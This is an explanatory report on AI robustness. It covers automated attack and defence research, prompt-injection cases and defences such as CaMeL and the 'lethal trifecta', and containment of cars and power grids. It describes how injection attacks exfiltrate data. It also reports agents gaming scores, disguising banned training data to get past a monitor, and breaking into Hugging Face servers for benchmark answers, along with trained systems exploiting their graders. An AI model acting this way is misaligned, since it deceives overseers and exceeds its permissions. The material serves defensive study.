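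The table combines results from an early version of the study with those that Carlini and colleagues published in the final one.

| Attacker | Course defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Many of the failures had little to do with robustness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in a usable form. It obtained gradients for 22 of them, made a one-step attack work on 13 and broke 11 with a many-step attack. None of the models in the early version broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow programming library, because they kept calling functions that version doesn't have. Models that program better would get past such obstacles. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also never found a way around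 gradients that a defence had scrambled, which is closer to a real research problem.

Even a perfect attacker would score below 100%, because the benchmark includes at least one defence like the adversarially trained classifier that Mądry and colleagues built in 2017. That classifier keeps slightly more than half its ordinary accuracy under standard attacks, so it would count as unbroken.

The benchmark's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no attacking model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 30% for Opus 4 is therefore weak evidence of how well 2026 models would do, and they would probably do much better.

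AI agents have also begun to improve the attack methods themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov and colleagues gave agents a library of more than 30 published algorithms for attacking language models and asked for better ones. The agents found algorithms that beat all of these, and some worked on a model that the agents had never practised on and that its developers had hardened against prompt injection. Most of the progress came from combining and tuning known ideas, and the agents did much worse without the library. The algorithms need access to the target's parameters, so they are a more direct threat to models that anyone can download than to those kept on a company's servers.

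*The Attacker Moves Second* explains that people still come up with most new attacks on ordinary computer systems, and that programs do best when an attack is a simple search, such as guessing a password. Fooling an image classifier turned out to be that kind of search, but the best jailbreaks have depended more on human ingenuity. AI may therefore help attackers most with jailbreaking, where earlier automated methods were weakest.

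An AI agent doesn't have to be an expert to be useful to attackers. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that agents can work in parallel and keep going when many attempts fail. In the early version of *AutoAdvExBench*, one attempt to break a defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model.

### AI agents as defenders

OpenAI uses an automated attacker to defend its Atlas browser. The company trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Before settling on an attack, the attacker sends a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and retests it several times. It can lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, whereas most earlier automated attackers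 caused only simple failures, such as a single wrong action.

OpenAI trains the browser agent on the attacks that still work, and uses the records to improve monitoring and other safeguards. By December 2025 it had released a model trained this way to all Atlas users. This is adversarial training with a better attacker, so it may have the same weakness against new attacks. In the later tests, GPT-6 Astra improved much more against OpenAI's own automated attacker than against attacks from outside competitions, which is consistent with that weakness.

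In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let AI agents do defensive research. Anthropic, whose fellows programme supported the study, wants to automate safety research so that it can keep pace as AI begins to build itself. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten bad behaviours in a small language model, one at a time. Two of the behaviours, complying with jailbreaks and following planted instructions, involve adversarial inputs. The other eight, such as making claims that a source doesn't support, can occur without an attacker.

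Each agent repeated the same cycle for up to 48 hours:

1. Read a survey of the literature and the other agents' results.
2. Propose a training method and write a short paper describing it.
3. Once a monitoring program has approved the code, train the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. Receive a score from three to five public benchmarks, and start again.

The jailbreak benchmarks used harmful requests disguised by an added string of tokens, a role-play or a rewording. The score was a geometric mean, so a method had to improve the model on every benchmark to score above zero.

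For all ten behaviours, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours each on a method for one of the behaviours. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. That comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run and the researchers received $150 an hour, which is better evidence that research is getting cheaper.

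In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. An existing model may therefore be able to help make its successor more robust, although the combined score doesn't show how much of the gain came from better resistance to jailbreaks or planted instructions.

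These are good results against fixed tests. The audit came closest to an adaptive attack. In it, an AI held conversations of up to five turns with the model to draw out bad behaviour, which is much weaker than an attack by an expert who studies the finished defence for weeks. For jailbreaks, the agents mostly combined extra safety training with a known way of editing the internal signal linked to refusal, so this progress also came from existing ideas.

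Other projects automate defence in similar ways. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that made a model less vulnerable to one family of jailbreaks. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) presents software that analyses the failures of tool-using agents and improves the checks around them. In *CAITLYN* (2026), a language model repeatedly alters candidate defences against planted instructions, and an ordinary program tests each one against fixed specifications.

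*CAITLYN* comes closest to a defence that a machine has discovered and checked. But a candidate defence that passes the check has only met the specifications, and nobody has written a specification that covers every hostile text. All these defences date from 2026, so none has yet been tested against years of attacks.

### Checking an attack is easier than checking a defence

Automated research works best when a program can score each attempt. A program can directly measure how well an attack on an image classifier works by running the classifier on the altered images and counting its mistakes. A defence has to work against attacks that nobody has tried yet, so any score for it is only a proxy for how well it works. Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later turned out not to work.

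This gives attackers an early advantage from automation. It also means AI can produce candidate defences much faster than anyone can identify the robust ones. Suppose one candidate in 100 is robust, and a standard test passes every robust candidate along with 20% of the others. Then only about 5% of the candidates that pass are robust, and producing a thousand times as many doesn't change that share. If a stronger automated attacker fails to break only 1% of the non-robust candidates, about half of those that pass are robust.

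Better attacks are very useful to defenders, who can test their defences with them. *Claudini* proposes that any new defence should, at a minimum, be tested against attacks developed by automated research. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) applies the same idea to ordinary software. After an AI agent repairs a program, further attacks test the repair, because a repair that stops the original exploit may fail against a different one.

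The test is only as good as the automated attacker, though, and agents trying to raise a score may cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In two thirds of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. In others, agents disguised banned training data to get it past the monitor. None of the methods the study reported came from these attempts, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. In a much more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into servers belonging to the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the solutions to a benchmark.

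An AI that invents defences could cheat in a way that is harder to notice, by finding one that stops the automated attacker but no other attack. The defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke in 2018 had a similar, unintended flaw, because they hid the gradients that attacks relied on.

### Who gets to move first

Defenders can attack their own systems before release, as companies do when they hire penetration testers to break into their networks. The leading laboratories will also have the best research AI before most attackers can use it. Open models trail the best closed ones by a few months, which gives a rough idea of the head start. A laboratory could use those months to search for weaknesses. Once it sells access to the model, though, its lead depends partly on safeguards that stop customers from using the model to develop attacks.

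Attackers have an advantage because they can study a defence after its designers have finished it. How much this helps them depends on where the model runs. A company can replace a model on its own servers for every user at once, as OpenAI did with Atlas. If resisting a known attack takes far less computing power than developing it, as in the Go experiments, attackers also need far more computing power than defenders to keep up with quick repairs. If people have downloaded the model, the developer can't make them install a repaired version, and an attack that works today will keep working on the old copies.

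An attacker needs to find only one weakness, while defenders have to find it first and fix it without creating another. Defenders can afford far more computing power than most attackers, but a hostile state with its own advanced AI might match them.

### Research by AI that attackers can fool

If advanced AI arrives before anyone has made AI robust, the systems researching robustness will themselves be exploitable. An attacker could plant instructions in a paper or on a web page that make a research agent leave a weakness in the next model. Chen and colleagues' agents could have encountered such instructions, because they searched the web before every new proposal.

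The simplest reply is to isolate the research. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* suggests training advanced systems on a network with no outside connection, or in a closed environment with only approved users. Isolation may hinder the research less than it seems. Chen and colleagues detected no loss in performance when they took away their agents' internet access, while removing the literature survey lowered it by nearly nine percentage points. Each result comes from a single run on one behaviour, but they suggest that agents could work from a library that people have checked.

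Isolation doesn't help when the attacker is the system being trained. Developers often use one AI to grade another, and training then rewards anything that gets a high grade, including answers that exploit the grader's mistakes. FAR.AI rates this danger as high. It is less worried about an AI that only inspects the finished model, because training doesn't directly reward fooling the inspector. But a company that changes its training after each failed inspection gives the model repeated chances to pass by accident. FAR.AI describes a similar result from a 2017 experiment, in which adversarial training taught a network to hide its gradients rather than resist attacks.

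Developers can try to reduce the danger by correcting the grader throughout training, limiting what the system being trained can learn about the grader, and inspecting the system's parameters, which it can't control directly. None of this is certain to work, but the AI doesn't have to be perfectly robust to do useful research. Each generation only has to be reliable enough to help build a somewhat more robust one.

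People don't have to trust the researcher if independent teams can attack the result for years, as they have with modern ciphers. A deliberately hidden weakness is the hardest case for this kind of testing, because a manipulated research agent could choose one it expects the testers to miss.

### How soon AI could take over the research

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By its own assessment in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it had already built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still setting the priorities.

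Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of AI Futures, a forecasting group, estimate in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, AI could complete tasks 14 to 19 times longer in March 2028 than in October 2026, going from a few days' work to two or three months' work. OpenAI's target is therefore plausible if the trend continues and applies to research as well as programming.

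*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives much later dates. Assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) expects it in 2047. The institute sets a demanding standard, requiring the AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

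The forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest, because an AI could do research on robustness long before it outperformed most lawyers and doctors. If AI began doing this research in 2028 and made it ten times faster, work that would otherwise take fifty years, as long as it took to get from wartime codebreaking to AES, would be finished in 2033. If AI couldn't do the research until the 2040s, human researchers would have much more time to find a solution first. Automation can't speed up every part of the process equally, since people learn to trust a defence partly by how long it survives real attackers.

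## How to secure a system whose model can be fooled

When models become robust may matter less than it seems, because a system can be secure even if its model isn't. Banks limit how much a clerk can pay out alone, which limits what a fraudster can steal by fooling one clerk. In the earlier example, attackers would fool the company's agents about 18 times a year. If ordinary software stops the agents from paying out more than $50 a day, and the company catches each attack within a day, the attacks would cost it at most $900 a year. A model ten times more robust would cut successful attacks to about two a year, but without a spending limit, one of those could cost far more than $900.

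*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* calls it "challenging but solvable" to protect a still-vulnerable advanced system from outside attackers, since a laboratory can isolate the system during training. Isolation doesn't work for an agent whose job is to read strangers' emails, so the company that deploys it has to limit what the agent can do after reading them.

### Fewer permissions

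The simplest limit is least privilege, an old rule of computer security that gives each part of a system only the permissions its job requires. An agent that summarises a mailbox needs to read messages but not send or delete them. If it lacks permission to do either, an instruction planted in a message can spoil the summary but do little else.

Some permissions are much more dangerous together than apart. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. One attack he describes used a tool for GitHub, a code-sharing site. An attacker could file a public bug report containing instructions, and an agent that read the report could then open the user's private code and publish it in a proposed change.

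Taking away any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, but it is hard to block every way an agent can send data out. An agent that can load a picture from the web can put stolen text into the picture's address, and whoever runs that website will receive it. Companies have mostly responded to such attacks by blocking the channel the attacker used, but they can't do this for users who create the dangerous combination themselves by connecting tools from several makers.

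Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from theft to sabotage. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, for example from a person who approves its actions. In Meta's example, the developer of an email assistant could let it read mail only from trusted senders, block its access to private data, or require a person to check any message to an untrusted recipient before it is sent.

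Some of these versions protect better than others. A list of trusted recipients probably wouldn't have stopped the resignation letter in OpenAI's demonstration, because most people's chief executive would be on it. Preventing that attack requires checking whether the user asked for the action.

### An email task under CaMeL

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), provides such a check. It builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed splitting an assistant into two language models, one that has tools but never sees untrusted text and another that reads untrusted text but has no tools.

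*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) traces a simple request through the design, in which a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The planning model sees only this request. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
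2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and keeps a record that the text came from an untrusted source.
3. The reading model looks for Bob's address in the email. The software accepts only an answer in the form of an email address, and marks it as untrusted too because it came from the email.
4. Before sending anything, the software checks a policy, which allows a message only to a trusted recipient. If the address isn't one the user already trusts, the software asks the user to approve it.

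Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's password-reset messages to a stranger. The planning model never receives this instruction. The reading model does, but it has no tools, and the program contains no step that forwards anything.

A cleverer attacker would write that Bob has a new address and give the attacker's own. The reading model may well return that address, and the program would then send the message there. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that the 2023 proposal, which splits the assistant into two models, doesn't prevent this. The policy check helps because the software has a record that the address came from the email. A stolen meeting reminder would do little harm, but the same trick works when the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document.

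CaMeL therefore guarantees that untrusted text can't add an action to the program. Ordinary software enforces this guarantee, so it holds however attackers word the text. Filters offer no such guarantee, and Willison considers one that catches 99% of planted instructions a failure because attackers will look for the other 1%. The Schneier on Security blog post *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) called CaMeL's design "an important advance".

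The policies are harder to get right than the program. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLoT* that CaMeL checks each action only just before it runs. If an agent may disconnect a computer from a company's network only after somebody has approved it, CaMeL may not discover a missing approval until the end of a long investigation. Their extension traces every path through the program before it starts and has the planning model fix any path that breaks a rule. It can also require that an action eventually happens, such as closing an incident ticket. The tracing simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

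### What the protection costs

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that in the original study it completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging jobs. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival design, reran CaMeL on the same benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival.

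A competitor has little reason to tune CaMeL well, and tuning greatly affects its performance. The planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before anyone has seen that output, so it does badly unless the tool's description gives the exact format. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) added such descriptions in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. One of the team helped invent CaMeL, so any bias probably favors CaMeL.

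Five models were tested on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, such as finding which of a chiller's sensors could reveal an overheating compressor. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. If better planners continue to lose less, the drop will shrink as models improve. But with only 112 tasks, each model's score has a margin of error of up to about nine points, so the trend is tentative.

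Most failures happened because the planning model wrote the program before the agent found important information. An ordinary agent that gets an unexpected result can try another tool, but a CaMeL agent can take only the paths already written into the program. In several cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued unchanged.

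The difficulty grows when an agent works by looking at a screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planning model write a program with branches for whatever might appear on the screen. The average program had about 40 branches, versus about 4 for AgentDojo tasks, and roughly half of its steps were fallbacks that never ran. This approach kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

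These losses don't include the full burden of policies, because Foerster's and Peters-Gill's teams both switched the policies off. A company that switches them on has to write and maintain rules for every tool, and either refuse more actions or interrupt the user more often. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, add that using two models adds delay, and estimate that having the second model read ten emails could take over ten seconds.

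### Gaps between agents and inside programs

Many companies now use several agents, with one handing out work to the others. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that protecting each agent separately isn't enough. In their example, a user asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details over Slack. One agent coordinated the work, a second fetched the details from a database, and a third sent messages. The database contained an instruction, planted by an attacker, to email the details to an outside address.

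The first two agents correctly treated the planted text as untrusted data. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user. The third agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker. A policy on recipients might have missed this too, because the outside address now seemed to come from a trusted source.

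The repair sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and software blocks any request whose wording depends on a tool's output. Peters-Gill and colleagues tried 949 attacks on each of five models:

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | With separate channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
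| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted all of the benchmark's standard attacks without any help, but Peters-Gill and colleagues note that people who adapted their attacks got past every leading model in the 2026 competition. The zeros in the last column are stronger evidence of security, because they are backed by an argument that the attack can't work. That argument assumes that the software tracks untrusted data correctly, which the current version sometimes fails to do. If untrusted data determines which branch of a program runs, the software can fail to record that a value depends on that choice.

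Attackers can also exploit steps already in the program. Foerster and colleagues hid a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. Programs for web tasks usually include a step that finds such notices and clicks to dismiss them, so the agent clicked the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. A policy could not easily prevent this, because a click may be harmless or disastrous depending on what is under it. The team tried comparing the screen with the page's code and asking a second model. Both make the attack harder, but neither is guaranteed to stop it.

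Information can also leak without any forbidden action. Tallam and Miller describe a program that reads a secret number and contacts a website that many times. Each contact is harmless, but the website's owner can learn the number by counting them.

### Cars and power grids

Most of the information a self-driving car gets is untrusted, because anyone can put something in front of its cameras, so separating requests from outside data doesn't help much. Engineers have other ways to protect physical systems, many of them older than modern AI.

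If an attacker covers the back of a stopped lorry with a pattern that makes a car's camera-based driving model classify the road as empty, an independent sensor such as radar can still detect the lorry, because the pattern doesn't change the radio echo. A second camera connected to a copy of the same model would probably lead to the same mistake.

The car also needs something that acts on the radar's warning. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complicated controller does the driving and a simple one stands by. The simple controller only has to bring the car to a safe stop, so engineers can verify it thoroughly. A monitor hands control to it while it still has room to do so. The distance it needs is

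d = v·t + v²/(2b),

where v is the car's speed, t the delay before the brakes act and b the rate at which they slow the car. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the distance is 10 + 33, or about 43 metres. The monitor therefore has to switch when the lorry is slightly more than 43 metres away. It doesn't need to establish why the model missed the lorry or whether anyone attacked it.

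At twice the speed, the car needs about 153 metres to stop, which may be farther than its radar can reliably detect a stopped vehicle. The simple controller therefore also depends on a speed limit that ordinary software enforces regardless of the driving model's output. Asking a person is too slow for braking, but it works for decisions that can wait, such as a change of destination.

| What the attacker makes the model do | What stops it |
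|---|---|
| Read a 50 km/h sign as 130 km/h | Software that also checks the limit on a stored map |
| Miss a stopped lorry | Radar and the simple controller |
| Drive to a different address | A passenger who must confirm the change |
| Brake hard for an obstacle that isn't there | Possibly radar, if hard braking requires both sensors to agree |
| Circle the block again and again | None of these layers |

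If both sensors must agree before the car brakes, an attacker can prevent braking by blinding either one. But if either sensor can trigger the brakes alone, the attacker only has to fool one to stop the car on a motorway. Engineers have to decide which mistake is worse. Checking each maneuver for safety also wouldn't catch the car that circles the block, because every turn it makes is legal and safe.

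A power grid is harder to protect this way because it can't stop safely, as a car can by parking at the roadside. Suppose an AI system recommends which lines to connect. Software can simulate each recommendation and reject any that would overload a line, a human operator can confirm the rest, and protective relays can disconnect a line that carries too much current, whatever the AI recommends. But disconnecting a line pushes its load onto others, and switching everything off would cause the blackout the attacker wanted. An attacker who falsifies the measurements could also fool the simulation if it uses the same data as the AI. Even if the simulation is accurate, a series of unwise recommendations that each pass these checks could leave the grid with too little spare capacity to survive the next storm.

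### When approval becomes routine

Most of these designs rely on a person to decide when the software can't. Suppose an agent asks its user to approve 200 actions a day and an attacker is behind one in 10,000. The user will see a malicious request about once every 50 days, after approving 9,999 harmless ones, and probably won't be reading carefully by then. If policies could handle all the obviously safe cases and leave the user four requests a day, one in 200 would be malicious, and the user would have a better chance of catching it.

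Willison doubts that careful people are immune to being tricked, and mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while tired and jet-lagged. Meta lists users who blindly confirm a warning among the ways its rule can fail. Tallam and Miller suggest that agents read harmless data freely, ask for a quick confirmation of small changes, and need stronger approval for irreversible actions such as bank transfers. That should reduce the number of requests, but somebody still has to decide whether Bob's new address is real, and attackers can fool that person too.

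### Tasks that consist of judging untrusted material

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any harmful action. This works well for many jobs. For example, an agent can book the flight its user chose without letting an airline's website control what else it does.

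But in some jobs, the model can do harm just by judging wrongly. CaMeL can prevent a job application with a hidden instruction from making the recruiter's agent send emails or open other files. The program still relies on the reading model to judge whether the candidate is suitable, and the attacker only wants it to answer yes. Models that detect malware, assess insurance claims or recognise pedestrians have the same problem. A company can limit the damage by having people review some of the decisions, but it can't make the decisions reliable without a more robust model or an independent source of information.

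When a user tells a general-purpose assistant to do whatever an email asks, the program depends on untrusted text from the start. *Design Patterns* concludes that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they and their defences rely on current language models.

Containment can replace robustness where people can specify in advance what a system may do, and where a wrong choice among the permitted actions does little harm. Much office work and many industrial processes meet both conditions. For work that depends on judging text from other people or images from a camera, it still matters when the robustness problem is solved.

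### Use by late 2026

Simple forms of containment are common. Power grids have had protective relays for about a century, and many agents ask for approval before risky actions. Stronger protection for agents is often optional. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, can run its tools in containers that limit their access to the rest of the computer, but users have to switch this on, according to *Inside the lethal trifecta* by the security company Sophos. OpenClaw's documentation says the containers are "not a perfect security boundary".

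Convenience also creates pressure to reduce human oversight. Willison reported in 2026, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, that Anthropic had made auto mode the default on several paid plans for Claude Code, its programming agent, which asks for approval less often in that mode. This may be sensible if people were approving nearly everything anyway, but it makes safety depend more on automated judgement.

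It is hard to say how many companies use a design as strict as CaMeL. The 2026 studies by Foerster, Nikolaou, Peters-Gill and their colleagues all tested it on benchmarks or simulated workflows rather than in products with ordinary users. The benchmark results give companies little reason to adopt it quickly. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, it added no security to GPT-5.5, which already resisted every attack without protection, and agents completed fewer tasks.

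## What each timing means for critical systems

A critical system is one whose failure can kill people or interrupt essential services, such as a power grid or a hospital. How much a fix for adversarial inputs would help depends on what operators already let models do and how long they keep using old models once better ones exist.

### Where critical systems use machine learning

Power stations, waterworks and factories run on operational technology, the computers and devices that control physical equipment. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. The document lists uses of AI by how close they are to the machinery.

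| Part of the plant | Use of machine learning |
|---|---|
| Sensors and valves | Supply the data that models train on |
| Local controllers | Small models detect anomalies, balance loads or help keep a process in a safe state |
| Control room | Models look for early signs of faulty equipment and alert the operators |
| Site-wide systems | Models forecast maintenance and make recommendations to operators |
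| Business network | Language models and agents handle office work and analyse data from the plant |

The list mixes established uses with possible ones, so it doesn't show how common each is. A model's place in the plant largely determines who can attack it. A language model in the office may read emails and documents from outside, so a stranger can send it an attack. To fool a model inside a controller, an attacker usually has to tamper with a sensor or break into the plant's network.

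That separation may not last. CISA reports that equipment makers increasingly build AI into their devices, for example to predict changes in a grid's frequency, and that some of these devices may need an internet connection to work.

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that by 2021 machine learning was already used outside industry, in hospitals, on roads and in military command centres. Many organisations also use it to detect malware and intruders. A hospital's malware detector may matter more to its patients than any model that reads scans, because an attacker who gets past it could disable all the hospital's computers.

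### Crimes and demonstrations

NIST's catalogue of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), includes a few crimes and many demonstrations by researchers.

| Target | What the attackers did | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Used masks, wigs and deepfakes against ID.me's face recognition | Fraudsters |
| Phishing detection | Cropped, masked or blurred images on fake web pages | Criminals |
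| Malware detection | Found a universal way past Cylance's detector | Researchers |
| Email filtering | Trained a substitute for Proofpoint's filter and used it to get past the original | Researchers |
| Network monitoring | Got past a detector for traffic between malware and the people controlling it | Researchers |
| Cars | Altered images so that a car swerved into the oncoming lane | Researchers |
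| Face recognition | Printed spectacle frames that let the wearer pass as someone else | Researchers |

The criminals used simple tricks. The researchers who attacked Cylance and Proofpoint found weaknesses in products that companies relied on, but Vassilev and colleagues write that these demonstrations did not lead to attacks in the wild. Most of the attacks they cite on medical models corrupt the training data or extract private health records, so they aren't adversarial inputs in the sense used here.

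The public evidence about military systems is thinner. Hava Siegelmann started a research programme on deceiving AI at DARPA, the American military's research agency. She told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, about a tank covered in tiny pictures of cows, which a vision system classifies as a herd of cows. Bruce Draper, who later ran the programme, was less alarmed and said that nothing had yet happened "that has given me nightmares".

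No adversarial input in these cases cut off anyone's electricity or harmed a patient. This is only mildly reassuring, because attackers gain little by fooling a model that forecasts when a pump will need repair. They will have more reason to try once models can open valves and switch power lines.

### Plants that use no AI

A power company that installs no AI can still be attacked with the help of other people's models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, has safeguards meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Anyone who jailbreaks such a model gets skilled help breaking into ordinary software, so the power company's security depends partly on OpenAI's safeguards. Expert testers have regularly got past the safeguards of earlier models.

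Open models add to the problem because their users can remove the safeguards, and these models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. If a power company updates its control equipment once a year, it installs each fix an average of six months after release. Some known weaknesses would then still be unpatched when anyone could download a model able to exploit them.

A cure for jailbreaks would stop people from misusing closed models, but it wouldn't do much to prevent the misuse of downloaded models unless it also survived retraining by the user. A company that runs critical systems therefore can't wait for AI developers to solve its problem, and has to repair its ordinary software faster whether the cure comes before or after advanced AI.

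### If the cure comes before advanced AI

An early solution would be easiest for operators, who could keep models out of dangerous jobs until robust ones were available. They would still have to find out whether the solution worked. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that testing by experts is not enough and that safety solutions must also be "age tested". Their example is Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. The proof passed peer review, but nobody found its flaw for years.

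A simple calculation shows how long the wait might be. Suppose that one promising defence in ten is really robust, and that each year attackers break half of the remaining weak ones. The chance that a defence is robust after surviving n years of attacks is then

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5ⁿ).

Suppose 10% of new defences are robust, and attackers break half of the remaining flawed ones each year. A defence that is still unbroken then has a 47% chance of being robust after three years and a 93% chance after seven. An operator who wanted to be 90% sure that a defence was robust would have to wait seven years. These rates are invented, but the long record of broken image defences makes a low starting figure reasonable.

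The years a defence has survived are evidence of its robustness only if capable people were trying to break it during that time. An unused design may survive for a decade because nobody has tried to break it. Automated attackers could shorten the testing period, though mainly for the kinds of weakness they are good at finding.

If a cure arrives gradually, or only just before advanced AI, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* predicts many of the same problems as with a late cure. People could still judge most of what the models did, so they might notice an attack, but they could easily miss one that was subtle or rare.

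An early solution would help regulators too. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that regulators can set higher and more specific standards when researchers have already built solutions. Without existing solutions, strict safety rules almost always come only after a catastrophe. For example, a regulator can hardly require every hospital to buy a robust model if nobody sells one.

### If the cure needs advanced AI

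For a particular plant, the vulnerable period starts when the operator installs a model that attackers can fool and ends when a robust one has replaced it. If the cure comes after installation, the length of the period is roughly

(year of cure − year of installation) + years of testing + years until replacement,

or the service life of the equipment, if that is shorter. Researchers can only shorten the first two terms. The third depends on budgets, contracts and maintenance schedules.

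Old equipment makes the third term longer. CISA notes that many plants rely on older equipment that lacks standard data formats and modern computing. A robust model may also need a larger network than an ordinary one, which may not fit on a controller built to run a very small model. Replacing a model on a company's server may take an afternoon, but replacing one inside hundreds of controllers could mean visiting every site and retesting the safety of each process.

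The plant may also become more fragile during the wait. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. In the first year after installation, operators can probably switch the AI off and run the plant by hand as before. Ten years later, some of those operators will have retired, so an attack that disables the AI will do more damage than it would have at the start.

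FAR.AI is more worried that a system trained in this period could learn to exploit the AI that grades it. It considers this risk lower when the system only learns to imitate people.

A system doesn't have to be sophisticated to exploit its grader. FAR.AI points to the Go experiments, where an attacker that started with random parameters was beating KataGo decisively after as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time, or 6% once KataGo had a defence against early passing. Human graders can be exploited too. In one case, training produced a system that fooled its human judges by only appearing to grasp an object.

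The same thing could happen with a system for running a power grid. Suppose a supplier trains an agent to propose switching plans and uses a second model to grade them. The agent might learn to produce plans that the grader overrates, such as ones that leave no spare line in case of a fault. Every customer would then have the flaw even though nobody attacked the supplier, and an attacker who discovered it could try to bring about the conditions in which it matters.

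The supplier can avoid much of this by grading the plans with an ordinary simulation of the grid, because the physics is well understood. No such simulation exists for deciding whether a contractor's email is honest, so an agent that reads emails would still need a human or AI grader, which can be wrong.

### If no cure ever comes

Without a cure, operators would have to rely permanently on containment. FAR.AI is mainly concerned with the larger problem of how countries could protect very capable AI systems that other countries can trick. It considers deterrence, agreements, and a lead so large that one side can defend itself against everyone else.

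Deterrence would work through the threat that a country could answer a serious attack with a cyberattack, political pressure or military force. Attackers who feared this would mostly confine themselves to spying, which is harder to notice, or to narrow operations such as Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment. FAR.AI thinks a similar balance already exists in information security.

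It also argues that the balance is unstable, for two reasons. The victim of a cyberattack often can't tell who did it, whereas a nuclear missile's launch site usually reveals who fired it. And even fairly amateurish criminals can cause serious disruption with ransomware, while only a few countries have nuclear weapons.

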